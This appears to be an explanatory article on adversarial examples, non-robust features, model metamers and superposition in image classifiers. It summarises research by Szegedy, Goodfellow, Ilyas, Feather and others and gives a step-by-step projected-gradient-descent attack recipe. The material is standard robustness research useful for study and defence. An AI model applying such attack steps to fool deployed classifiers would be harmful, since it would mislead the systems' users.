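# Adversarial examples, non-robust features and model metamers as evidence of alien representations

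## Adversarial examples, features and metamers explained

Adversarial examples and model metamers are artificial inputs to which neural networks and people respond differently. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, most often a photograph, with a small change that makes a network misclassify it, though people usually cannot see the change. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces the same internal activity in a network as a real photograph but often looks like mere noise to people. Both raise the question of whether networks represent the world in a way foreign to human perception.

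The question matters even when nobody is trying to fool a network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of a network that passes every test of bird recognition. The network may still have learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

### What an image classifier computes

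An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The network transforms these numbers in stages, and an image's representation at a given stage is the pattern of activations it produces there. The last stage gives each possible label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Many of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

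A feature is a function that takes an input and returns a number a model can use to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the example of a function that measures how "furry" an image is, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature doesn't have to be visible to people. Some features are non-robust, which means they predict the label on ordinary data but a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse them.

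Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight in the network increases slightly. Training nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times.

The same calculation works on the image. With the weights held fixed, backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient for the weights, computes the gradient for the pixels just as efficiently. This gradient shows whether raising each of the 150,528 input numbers a little would raise or lower the loss, and so which way to change each one to increase the loss.

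### Building an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify altered versions of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The changes were so faint that the paper's figure magnifies them tenfold.

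They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

Later work usually fixes the size in advance. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make, as measured by some norm. Under the maximum norm, no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. A targeted attack, one that aims at a particular wrong label, then runs as follows under the maximum norm:

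1. Choose a photograph x, a target label t and a budget ε.
2. Run the photograph through the network and compute the loss for t, which is high while the network's output is far from t.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.
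6. Repeat from step 2 until the network outputs t or the allotted steps run out.

In symbols, each round replaces x with Π[x − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))], where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π pulls the image back as in step 5. This method is called projected gradient descent. An untargeted attack replaces t with the true label y and increases the loss instead of decreasing it, so the image can end up in any wrong class. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms for the simplest case, a single step of size ε.

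The best-known adversarial example came from that single step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They computed x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) with ε = 0.007, and GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The attack was untargeted, so they had not chosen the gibbon label in advance. Goodfellow later wrote in a blog post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication, which would make the two published panda images identical.

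Goodfellow and colleagues offered an arithmetic explanation of why such small changes to an input can have such large effects. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of a weight is m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. For a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs and ε = 0.007, that is about 1,050m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are similar in size, they would typically move the sum by less than 3m.

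A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but they argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. Their argument explains why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output, but it leaves open whether the patterns the weights pick out correspond to anything real in the world.

The perturbation budget only roughly tracks what people notice. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, producing an image at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. Random noise at the same distance leaves the goldfinch recognizable. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

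### Adversarial training

The main defence is to put the attack inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, projected gradient descent attacks the current network, and a training step then adjusts the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Because this changes the network, the next batch needs a new attack.

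Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on MNIST against their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also found that robust models need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. The scheme protects only against perturbations in the allowed set. If the loss is low for the worst of these, none of them can fool the network, but a larger or different kind of change still might.

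Training on random noise protects a network much less than training on adversarial examples. In earlier MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on single-step attacks cut that rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size cut it only to 86.2%.

### Metamers, from colour vision to networks

The word "metamer" comes from colour science. Light with a wavelength of 580 nanometres looks yellow, and a suitable mix of light at 560 and 620 nanometres looks exactly the same (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024, *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*). The retina has three classes of cone cell for colour, and a cone's signal does not record which wavelengths produced it. The brain therefore receives three numbers instead of a full spectrum, and later stages of vision cannot recover the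 lost information.

Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, write this as linear algebra. A spectrum sampled every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 is a list of 81 numbers, which a matrix reduces to three. Two lights look alike when the matrix gives the same three numbers for both, so lights can differ along 78 dimensions without anyone noticing. These differences are physically real. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell observed that holding a coloured filter between the eye and two matching lights could make them look different, which could not happen if the lights were identical.

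A model metamer is a synthetic input whose activations at a chosen stage of a model match those of a natural input. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the activations match.

The later stages then match too, because each computes only from what came before, so the model gives the metamer the same label as the original. Metamer generation uses the pixel gradient, as an attack does, but it holds the representation constant and lets the image change freely, whereas an attack changes the output while keeping the image nearly constant.

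An invariance is a difference between inputs that a system ignores by giving them the same representation. Recognition requires invariances, since a system must still identify a dog when the dog turns its head. Metamers test whether people also have the model's invariances.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

An adversarial example shows that a model is sensitive to a difference that people ignore, while an unrecognisable metamer shows that a model is insensitive to a difference that people notice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) made this contrast precise using an "oracle", a stand-in for the human judge. In a failure of sensitivity, the model's decision changes but the oracle's label does not. In a failure of invariance, the oracle's label changes but the model's output, or its activations at some stage, do not.

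To produce failures of invariance, the researchers built a network that can run backwards. They combined the class scores from one ImageNet photograph with all the remaining information from another, then computed the corresponding image. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes.

As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the same mistake can be one of sensitivity or invariance, depending on which image is used for comparison. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog", the mistake is one of sensitivity when the picture is compared with a similar cat that the network labels correctly, and one of invariance when it is compared with a dog that the network also labels "dog". Limiting the size of the change, or requiring that activations match, distinguishes the two cases.

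Feather and colleagues show how the failures relate by means of four overlapping sets, all defined around one reference image.

| Set | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Same class for humans | every input that people put in the reference image's class |
| Human metamers | inputs that people cannot tell apart from the reference image |
| Same class for the model | every input that the model puts in the reference image's class |
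| Model metamers | inputs with the same activations as the reference image at a chosen stage |

An adversarial example, on this scheme, is a human metamer that falls outside the model's class. A model is fully robust when all the human metamers lie inside the model's class. It passes the metamer test when all the model metamers lie inside the humans' class. (They need not be human metamers as well. People can often spot differences that have no bearing on what the object is, and it would be unfair to count those against a model built only to recognise objects.)

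Robustness and the metamer test concern different pairs of sets, and neither implies the other. A classifier that outputs "panda" for every image is perfectly robust, because no small change to an image can alter its output, but all images are metamers of one another at that output. Conversely, for a weighted sum computed directly on raw pixels, a photograph's only metamer at the pixel stage is itself, which people recognise easily. Yet changing each pixel by at most ε can still shift the sum by εmn.

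Fixing one failure can worsen the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits if no pixel value changed by more than 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). But changes within that limit can make one digit look like another to people, and the guarantee means the network still gives the old answer. The network agreed with people on 60% of such images made by an automated method and 12% of those made by hand.

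A budget of 0.4 is very large, and handwritten digits are unusually simple, so the result does not show what happens with photographs at small budgets. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training in that setting made metamers easier for people to recognise.

### Four claims in one word

An alien representation is one that tracks differences people cannot perceive, or ignores differences they can. To call a network's features alien can mean any of four things:

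- People cannot perceive the feature.
- The feature is real: it predicts the label on new, natural images, and is not an accident of one training set or one training run.
- Different models share the feature.
- Training cannot easily remove the feature.

Each can be true without the rest. An infrared camera detects light that is real but invisible to people, and other cameras of the same kind detect it too, but a simple filter removes it. A quirk from one network's random starting weights might also be invisible to people and quite hard to remove, yet predict nothing and appear in no other network.

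Ilyas and colleagues hold that non-robust features are imperceptible, real and widely shared. They regard adversarial training as a way to stop a network from using these features, so they do not claim that the features are hard to remove.

For invariances, the questions have to be reversed because they concern what the model ignores. They become whether people notice the difference that the model ignores, whether it bears on the correct label, whether other models ignore it too, and whether a change in training would make the model respond to it. The answers need not match those for adversarial examples. Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers of a standard network were generally unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people, which suggests that much of what such a network ignores is specific to that network.

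## The view that models use real features people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues left open whether the patterns behind adversarial changes carry any true information about an image. Until 2019, most researchers assumed that these patterns carry none. They saw adversarial examples as quirks that arose because images have so many dimensions or because a network had overfitted (learned accidental details of its training images). They expected better training methods and larger datasets to eventually remove these quirks.

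Ilyas and colleagues argued that the patterns people cannot see are real evidence about the label. On this view, a network that uses them is doing what its training rewarded, and an attack succeeds by altering them. The researchers called adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", meaning features that still predict the label on images outside the training set.

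### The planet Erm

In a blog post about the work, Ilyas and colleagues introduce the idea with a story. The planet Erm is home to the Nets, who are blind except when they look at 32-by-32-pixel images from a secret collection called See-Far. The name is a pun on CIFAR-10, a dataset that also has 32-by-32 images in ten classes. A Net's social rank depends on how well it sorts the images into ten categories, although neither the images nor the categories mean anything to it. As Nets grow older, they discover more patterns that help with the sorting and name the most predictive ones, such as TOOGIT, a strong sign of a "1", and GAB, a strong sign of a "4".

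One day some Nets find a machine learning paper written by humans. One figure shows a "2", then a GAB, then the sum of the two, with the caption "adversarial example". The sum is obviously a "4" to the Nets, and they cannot understand why humans think the first and last images belong to the same class. They read on, wondering what other useful patterns humans have missed.

Much like the Nets, a network in training receives pixel values and labels but no information about ears, fur or human eyesight. The story proves nothing by itself, but it depends on the claim that GABs predict "4" on unaltered images, which an experiment can check. If GABs were only an accident of how one Net learned, the humans would be right to ignore them.

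### Useful features and robust features

To make the claim precise, Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, so that the label y is either +1 or −1. They rescale every feature f so that its value f(x) on an image x averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. Writing E for the average over images and their labels, they define three kinds of feature:

- A feature is **ρ-useful** (rho-useful), for some ρ above 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
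- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful** (gamma-robustly useful), for some γ above 0, if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where δ is a perturbation within the budget.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

When the two labels are equally common, E[y · f(x)] is the correlation between the feature and the label. A value of 1 means that the feature always matches the label. The second formula takes the same average after an attacker has changed each image to make that average as low as possible. For a non-robust feature, the result is negative, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average.

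The objective in ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones. In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss is −E[y · (b + Σ w · f(x))]. Expanded, it has one term for each feature, −w · E[y · f(x)], which is the negative of the weight times the feature's usefulness. The loss does not include the perturbation δ. If a detector of fur and an invisible speckle pattern both have a usefulness of 0.3, training increases their weights equally. Practical losses are more complicated, but ordinary training still computes them only from unperturbed images.

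Robustness affects the weights only in adversarial training, where the loss includes the perturbation δ. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* sums up the view by describing gradient descent as "too smart", not "too dumb", because it found predictive patterns that its designers had not thought to rule out.

### Four hundred weak signals

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which a fragile feature is more useful than a sturdy one.

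Suppose each input consists of 401 numbers and has a label y, which is either 1 or −1. The first number equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other 400 equals 0.2y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these 400 numbers is nearly useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 58% of the time.

Their average is much more reliable. Averaging 400 independent noises divides the standard deviation by √400 = 20, to 0.05, while the mean stays at 0.2y. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.997% of the time.

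Now give an attacker a budget of 0.4 under the maximum norm. This is less than half the standard deviation of the noise in any single weak coordinate. The attacker shifts all 400 by 0.4 against the label, which moves their mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. The average is now wrong 99.997% of the time. The same shift takes the first coordinate from 1 to 0.6 at worst, so its sign survives. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, with features rescaled as they require, the figures are these:

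| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.50 |
| One weak coordinate | 58% | 0.20 | 42% | −0.20 |
| Average of 400 weak coordinates | 99.997% | 0.97 | 0.003% | −0.97 |

The best possible classifier for this task adds up the evidence from all 401 coordinates, weighted by its strength. In log-odds, the first coordinate contributes about 3, and the 400 weak ones together typically contribute about 32. The first coordinate is the only robust feature, but it has little influence on the classifier's output.

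Tsipras and colleagues proved that high accuracy on ordinary inputs limits accuracy under attack for any classifier in their task. When the first coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19e against an attacker who can shift each coordinate by twice the weak signal. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution and applies even to a classifier designed with perfect knowledge of it. Adversarial training of a linear classifier produces one that does not use the weak coordinates and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

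This shows that a feature can be both real and non-robust. But Tsipras and colleagues created the 400 weak signals themselves, and it takes experiments to find out whether photographs contain anything similar. They found a first hint in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. When they trained a standard classifier on only the well-correlated pixels, it was robust without adversarial training.

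### Filtering a dataset through a robust model

Deep networks do not allow such a simple deletion, because nobody has a list of the features they use. Ilyas and colleagues got round this by using a robust model as a filter. They treated the activations in the last layer before the class scores as the model's features, and built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
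2. Take a training photograph x with label y and record its activations in that layer.
3. Pick a second training photograph at random, whatever its label.
4. Adjust the pixels of the second photograph by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its activations are as close as possible to those of x.
5. Put the resulting image in the new training set with the label y.
6. Repeat for every photograph in the original set.

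This is nearly the procedure for making a model metamer, except that it starts from another photograph, chosen at random, instead of from noise. Features that the robust model does not use should stay roughly as they were in that second photograph, assuming that gradient descent does not change them. Because the class of that photograph is unrelated to y, those features cannot help predict y.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the robustified images, with no attacks during training, and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

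| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attack budget 0.25 | Attack budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on the robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on ordinary photographs has almost no defence against adversarial attacks. A network trained the same way on the robustified set kept 48% accuracy under the weaker attack, and attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not lower this meaningfully. Since only the images had changed, vulnerability must depend partly on the training data. The result was the same when the new network had a different design from the robust model used to make the images, so the images were not merely transferring that model's weights.

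The filter is far from perfect, as the gap between 48% and 82% shows. Some of the loss is the usual drop from training images to new ones. Under the weaker attack, the network correctly classified 77% of the robustified training images and 62% of robustified images it had not seen. The rest of the loss, from 62% to 48%, appeared when the network was tested on natural images instead of robustified ones.

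A standard network's activations can be matched with hardly any visible change to an image, so most images in the control set still look like the second photograph but carry the label of the first. Most of the set therefore looks mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on it classified natural photographs with 87.68% accuracy.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The other construction pursues this oddity and makes it stricter, by limiting how far each image may change. Ilyas and colleagues built the relabelled sets as follows:

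1. Train a standard network on the original training set.
2. For each photograph x with label y, choose a target label t. In one version t is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, and the last class wraps round to the first.
3. Run a targeted attack on x, with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, to make the network output t.
4. Put the altered image in the new training set with the label t.

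On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 input numbers, that is a change of about 0.009 per number on a scale from 0 to 1. People still see a dog, but the image is labeled "cat", and in the fixed-target version every dog has the same wrong label. A new network then learns from these images alone and is tested on the original test set with its correct labels.

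The test discriminates between the two accounts of adversarial examples. Suppose the perturbations exploited mere quirks of the first network. The new network would then learn to look for those quirks, and because they have no connection with the classes of natural photographs, it would fail on the test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, spell out this prediction in their reply to commentators. The results went the other way:

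| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had built later to check for overfitting to the original test set. Accuracy there was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

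Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes involved, so if each of these is equally common in the test set, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. But neither relabelled set could have taught a network to do this. Random targets make all nine labels about equally common, and fixed targets give the dog photographs, which are the majority, some other label.

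The fixed-target result is more striking than the random-target result, although its accuracy is lower. With random targets, an image's visible content doesn't predict its label, so it doesn't compete with the invisible signal. Random targets may also let the network learn from features that people can see. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by up to 0.1. Random relabelling reduces the feature's correlation with the label to zero, but the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each target. This creates a faint correlation that a network might learn from.

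Fixed targets rule this out. If all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats", the same feature starts out perfectly correlated with the wrong class, and a nudge of 0.1 only weakens that correlation from −1 to −0.9. What people can see in the images also now predicts every training label. A network that relied on it would learn to call dogs "cats" and would get almost everything wrong on the real test set. The actual network learned enough from the invisible signal to reach 43.7% accuracy on that test set, even though an easy, visible rule was available in training.

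Ilyas and colleagues tested the network against shifted labels, where "cat" was the right answer for a dog, to see how far it had followed the visible rule. It scored 16.2%. They then rebuilt the fixed-target set by attacking a robust model, whose predictions mostly stay the same under small perturbations. A network trained on that set did follow the visible rule, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones. The standard model's perturbations must therefore have contained something that the robust model's lacked.

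But the random-target set built from the robust model gave 25.2%, clearly above chance. This suggests that some of the 63.3% in the main experiment may also come from leaked robust features, which is another reason to give more weight to the fixed-target figure.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets and got accuracy well above chance on all of them. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a simple class of networks can learn this way. Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed-target set to argue that shared non-robust features explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

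### Two ways of measuring distance

The experiments don't explain why useful features are so often fragile. Ilyas and colleagues address this question with a two-class model simple enough for proofs. Points of class y, which is either +1 or −1, follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how widely the points spread in each direction. Training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed points most probable. The classifier labels a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

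The Σ⁻¹ in that expression divides each direction by its variance, so a step of a given size counts for more in directions where the data vary little. The corresponding measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is derived from the data. The attacker's budget uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike and which people chose as a rough stand-in for what they can see. Non-robust features lie in the directions where a step is short in Euclidean distance but long in Mahalanobis distance.

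Suppose, as a two-dimensional example of the effect, that the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the points have a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. The second direction separates the classes better, even though the means are closer together in it, because each mean lies two standard deviations from zero there and only one in the first. The classifier gives the two coordinates weights of 1 and 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time. At the centre of the positive class, its score is 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and changes the answer, while lowering the first by the same amount reduces it only to 4.8.

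For the general case, Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker pay a penalty for the size of each perturbation, with a constant C setting the price. They proved that the attacker can then raise the loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a fixed total variance, this quantity is smallest when Σ is a multiple of I, so that the clouds are perfectly round and the two distances agree up to scale. In two dimensions with C = 2, it equals 6 if both variances are 1. If they are 1.4 and 0.6, which add up to the same total, it rises to about 36. (The loss here measures how improbable a point is under the model, so the theorem does not count misclassifications directly.)

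Adversarial training, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, learns the true means but a distorted covariance:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

With a budget of zero, λ is infinite and Σᵣ equals Σ. As the budget grows, λ falls and the formula adds spread in every direction, with the largest effect where the data varied least. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 10 changes the weights from 1 and 40 to about 0.84 and 0.85, so the classifier relies much less on its more predictive feature. As a result, a shift of 0.2 no longer changes the classification of the point at the centre of the class, but accuracy on ordinary points drops from 98.7% to about 86%.

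The same change explains why the pixel gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people, which Tsipras and colleagues had noticed in real networks. In the example, the gradient of the standard classifier points 83 degrees away from the line joining the two class means. After adversarial training the angle is about 40 degrees, so the direction that most changes the output is closer to the direction from one class to the other.

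Robustness does not always reduce accuracy in this way. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a non-robust classifier because it uses every predictive feature, including unnecessary ones.

### A human phenomenon

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on the perturbation budget, and people set the budget so that the allowed changes do not affect their own judgement. In the task with 400 weak signals, cutting the budget from 0.4 to 0.1 would make the average of the weak coordinates a robust feature, correct 97.7% of the time under attack, without any change to the data or the classifier. A designer who wants a network to share human preferences among features has to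 build those preferences into the training, and Ilyas and colleagues see adversarial training as one way to do this.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also draws a conclusion about methods for explaining a network's decisions. One common kind highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. If the network relied partly on non-robust features, a complete explanation has to include them, and people will see meaningless speckle. Some methods smooth the speckle away or otherwise favour tidy-looking explanations, which makes the result easier to read but hides part of what decided the answer. An explanation of a standard model therefore cannot be both fully faithful to the model and fully meaningful to people. Processing after training cannot fix this, so the model has to be trained to rely on different features. How much this matters in a given case depends on how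 much of the decision rests on non-robust features, which the argument does not quantify.

### Other causes of adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues accept that overfitting and other defects can also produce adversarial examples, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features. They argue that fixing such defects would not be enough, because networks could still rely on features that are predictive but fragile.

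Engstrom and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may depend on the network as well as the dataset. They note that a useful non-robust feature may exist in the data without every network learning it, and that perhaps only certain network designs can learn the features responsible.

They also concede that their definitions are looser than the idea they had in mind. A feature could add together a visible, useful signal and a fragile, useless one. If the fragile part is strong enough, the sum meets the definition of useful but non-robust, even though no part of it is both invisible and informative. The fixed-target experiment can exclude such hybrids. An attack would flip only the useless part and leave the visible part attached to the wrong label, so a network that learned from the hybrid would fail on the real test set.

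The original experiments did not measure what share of adversarial examples the theory explains. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both constructions but found that weak attacks often succeed through what they call "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained network.

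## The view that adversarial examples come from how networks store concepts

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to predictive patterns in photographs that people cannot see. Crawford and colleagues found blind spots in individual networks, which suggests looking for a cause in the network itself. One such explanation is that a network packs so many features into each layer that they interfere with one another, and attacks exploit the interference. Another is that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that every photograph is close to every class. If either is right, the pattern that makes a network label a panda a "gibbon" need not contain any information about gibbons.

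### Overlapping directions

Many researchers assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. An image's representation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Later layers read a feature by measuring how far the representation extends along its direction. This works perfectly if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer can have only as many such directions as it has dimensions. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, the last layer before the class scores has 512 dimensions for 1,000 ImageNet classes.

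Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how small networks get round this limit. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the read-out of feature j as

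aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's value, vⱼ is its direction and the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the interference. It stays small on natural images if features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any one image.

Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps 100 others by 0.3 each. If a photograph without a cat contains one of those other features at a value of 1, the "cat" read-out still rises by 0.3. The network can cancel this false signal by subtracting 0.3 and then applying a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. But an attacker can raise all 100 features by 0.1. This change has the same Euclidean length as raising one feature by 1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, but it raises the read-out by 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.

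The worst case is slightly worse still. If a change of length r alters "cat" by δ₀ and the others by δ₁ to δ₁₀₀, the read-out moves by δ₀ + 0.3(δ₁ + … + δ₁₀₀). This is largest when every δ is proportional to its coefficient in the sum, and it then equals

r × √(1² + 100 × 0.3²) = r√10 ≈ 3.2r

Without any overlap, the attacker could shift the read-out by at most r. With overlap, nine-tenths of the worst-case shift comes through features other than "cat". A random change of the same length would typically shift the read-out by about 0.3r.

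Storing many features in few dimensions makes large overlaps unavoidable. When M features are stored as directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of a feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to at least M/d on average across features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that average is at least 5, and a sum of 5 gives a worst-case shift of √5 r, or about 2.2r.

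### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough for every overlap to be visible. Each network is trained to compress a list of feature values into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct the list. Its weights show how much each input feature affects each reconstructed one. Without superposition, the weights for the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and with it they are something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap and an attacker can use all of the extra entries.

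Vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The attacks had one-tenth the norm of the average input. More data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

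Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments by intervening in both directions. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 units. They varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, from every feature appearing in every input to each appearing in a tenth of inputs. Rarer features interfere less often, so the networks pack in more of them. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. In each pair, a positive value of one feature pushes the read-out of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

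Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which complicates this comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, which would hide the effect rather than create it. In their other intervention, they kept the sparsity fixed and trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how their features overlap seems to matter as well as how much.

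Critics have suggested that the number of features might matter more to such results than their overlap, because a network that stores more features gives an attacker more to manipulate. An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues helps separate the two effects. Their inputs contain several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. Because this rule is explicit, they could recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

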